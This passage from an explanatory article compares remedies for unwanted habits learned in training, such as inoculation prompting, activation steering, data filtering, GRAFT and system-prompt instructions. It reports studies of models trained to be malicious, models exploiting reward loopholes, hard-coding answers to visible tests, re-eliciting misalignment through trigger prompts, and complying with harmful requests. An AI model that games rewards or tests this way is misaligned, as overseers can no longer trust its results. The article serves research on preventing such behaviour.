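Both methods can block habits that the developer wants to keep. When Grant and colleagues put the malicious answers in capital letters, an unprotected model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 54.8% with inoculation and 50.8% with steering. Stronger settings blocked the malice almost completely, but they also blocked the capitals. An instruction against goblins might similarly make the same answers less playful.

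Inoculation is also much better at preventing a habit than at removing one. When the model was already strongly malicious and training continued on malicious answers, inoculation lowered its rating for malice by only 0.7 points compared with unprotected training, while steering lowered it by 61. In some other tests, inoculation worked somewhat better against an existing trait when it used one fixed instruction instead of alternating among three, but it was still far less effective than steering. Steering can also stop a habit of style. In Qwen3-4B, it reduced the rating for pirate speech from 95.2 to 2.5.

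Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the model writes its own training answers. Asking for a habit makes it more common in those answers, and the reward can then reinforce it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every answer when the training prompt pointed towards it, but almost never did so when the researchers removed the hint. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking. It also reports that Anthropic used the method in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

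Inoculation may also work poorly when the training prompt is too vague. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language but apparently not for creatures, which made it a weak form of inoculation, and the goblin habit still spread. In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues found that specific instructions worked better than vague ones, so a training prompt that explicitly asked for goblins might have done more to stop the habit from spreading. Nobody has published a test of this.

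Some prompts can still bring out the trait in an inoculated model. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave misaligned answers even under some harmless system prompts. Africa and Holmes replace the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type. For a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after inoculation in English and 0.1% after inoculation with the token. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment.

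A remaining trigger is less serious for a style tic. It is fine for the model to mention goblins when a user asks for them, but it would be a problem if the model started mentioning them again when a user asked only for a playful tone.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes examples of the tic from the next model's training data. A search for "goblin" also finds fairy tales and questions about fantasy games, and deleting these leaves the model with fewer good examples of when to use the word. A language model can judge each use in context, but this costs more than a search, and the model makes some mistakes.

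The recurrence for training on earlier models' answers can be used to estimate what share of the metaphors a filter must remove. Suppose half of each new fine-tuning set comes from the previous model (η = 0.5), and reward training makes creature metaphors seven times as common in each generation (m = 7). Without a filter, the habit grows by a factor of about 3.5 per generation while it is rare. Removing a share f of the metaphors reduces that factor to 3.5 · (1 − f), so the filter must remove more than 71% of them to stop the growth.

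A list of banned words can fail even if it catches most creature metaphors today. If it contains "goblin" and "gremlin" but not "raccoon", raccoon metaphors still become 3.5 times as common in each generation. Filtering also leaves the reward in place, so the next round of reinforcement learning can bring back any habit that the policy still produces occasionally. The remaining examples might pass on some of the old style through subliminal learning.

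GRAFT, a method by Ward and colleagues, keeps the flagged examples but stores what the model learns from them in separate parameters, which the developer deletes before release. In Africa and Holmes's tests, it usually left less of the unwanted behaviour than inoculation did, but it could also remove useful learning. On one coding task, a Gemma model trained with GRAFT hard-coded answers to the visible tests in 2.3% of cases, compared with 5.4% for inoculation with the new token. But it solved only 32.3% of the problems correctly, compared with 62.8% for inoculation.

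### Instructing the finished model

An instruction in the system prompt is the quickest remedy, and the only one of these that needs no access to training. A developer can also remove it quickly. But like the Codex line about goblins, it doesn't change the model's parameters, and the habit may persist despite the instruction.

Prompt instructions can reduce a behaviour without eliminating it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to comply with harmful requests, which it then did every time. When a system prompt told it to refuse them, it still complied with 26.2%, while the original model complied with none. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, one-line instructions against the "not X, but Y" construction removed only about 70% of its uses.

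A model can probably follow a ban on particular words more easily than a ban on a way of arguing. But a word ban misses whatever a word filter would miss, and it takes up space in every conversation, including the many in which the model would not have mentioned goblins anyway.

### Comparison of the remedies

| Remedy | What the developer must know beforehand | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
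| Dropping the reward signal | Which signal favours the habit | Habits already learned |
| BiasReducer or fixing neurons | The feature and how to measure it | Preferences for other features, or a reversed bias |
| Ensemble of reward models | Nothing about the habit | Errors that all the models share |
| KL penalty or early stopping | How strong a penalty to use or when to stop | A weaker form of every change, wanted or not |
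| Bounded reward | The score at which the reward should level off | Small bonuses at ordinary scores |
| Penalty with a ceiling | The feature and an acceptable rate | Similar features that nobody listed |
| Confining the habit to one prompt, as Zhao and colleagues did | The prompt under which the reward applies | The habit under that prompt |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the habit, before training | The habit under some prompts, and most of any habit learned earlier |
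| Filtering the data | How to recognise the tic in context | Unlisted variants, and a reward that can recreate the habit |
| Instruction in the prompt | The habit as it appears in the finished model | The habit in the parameters |
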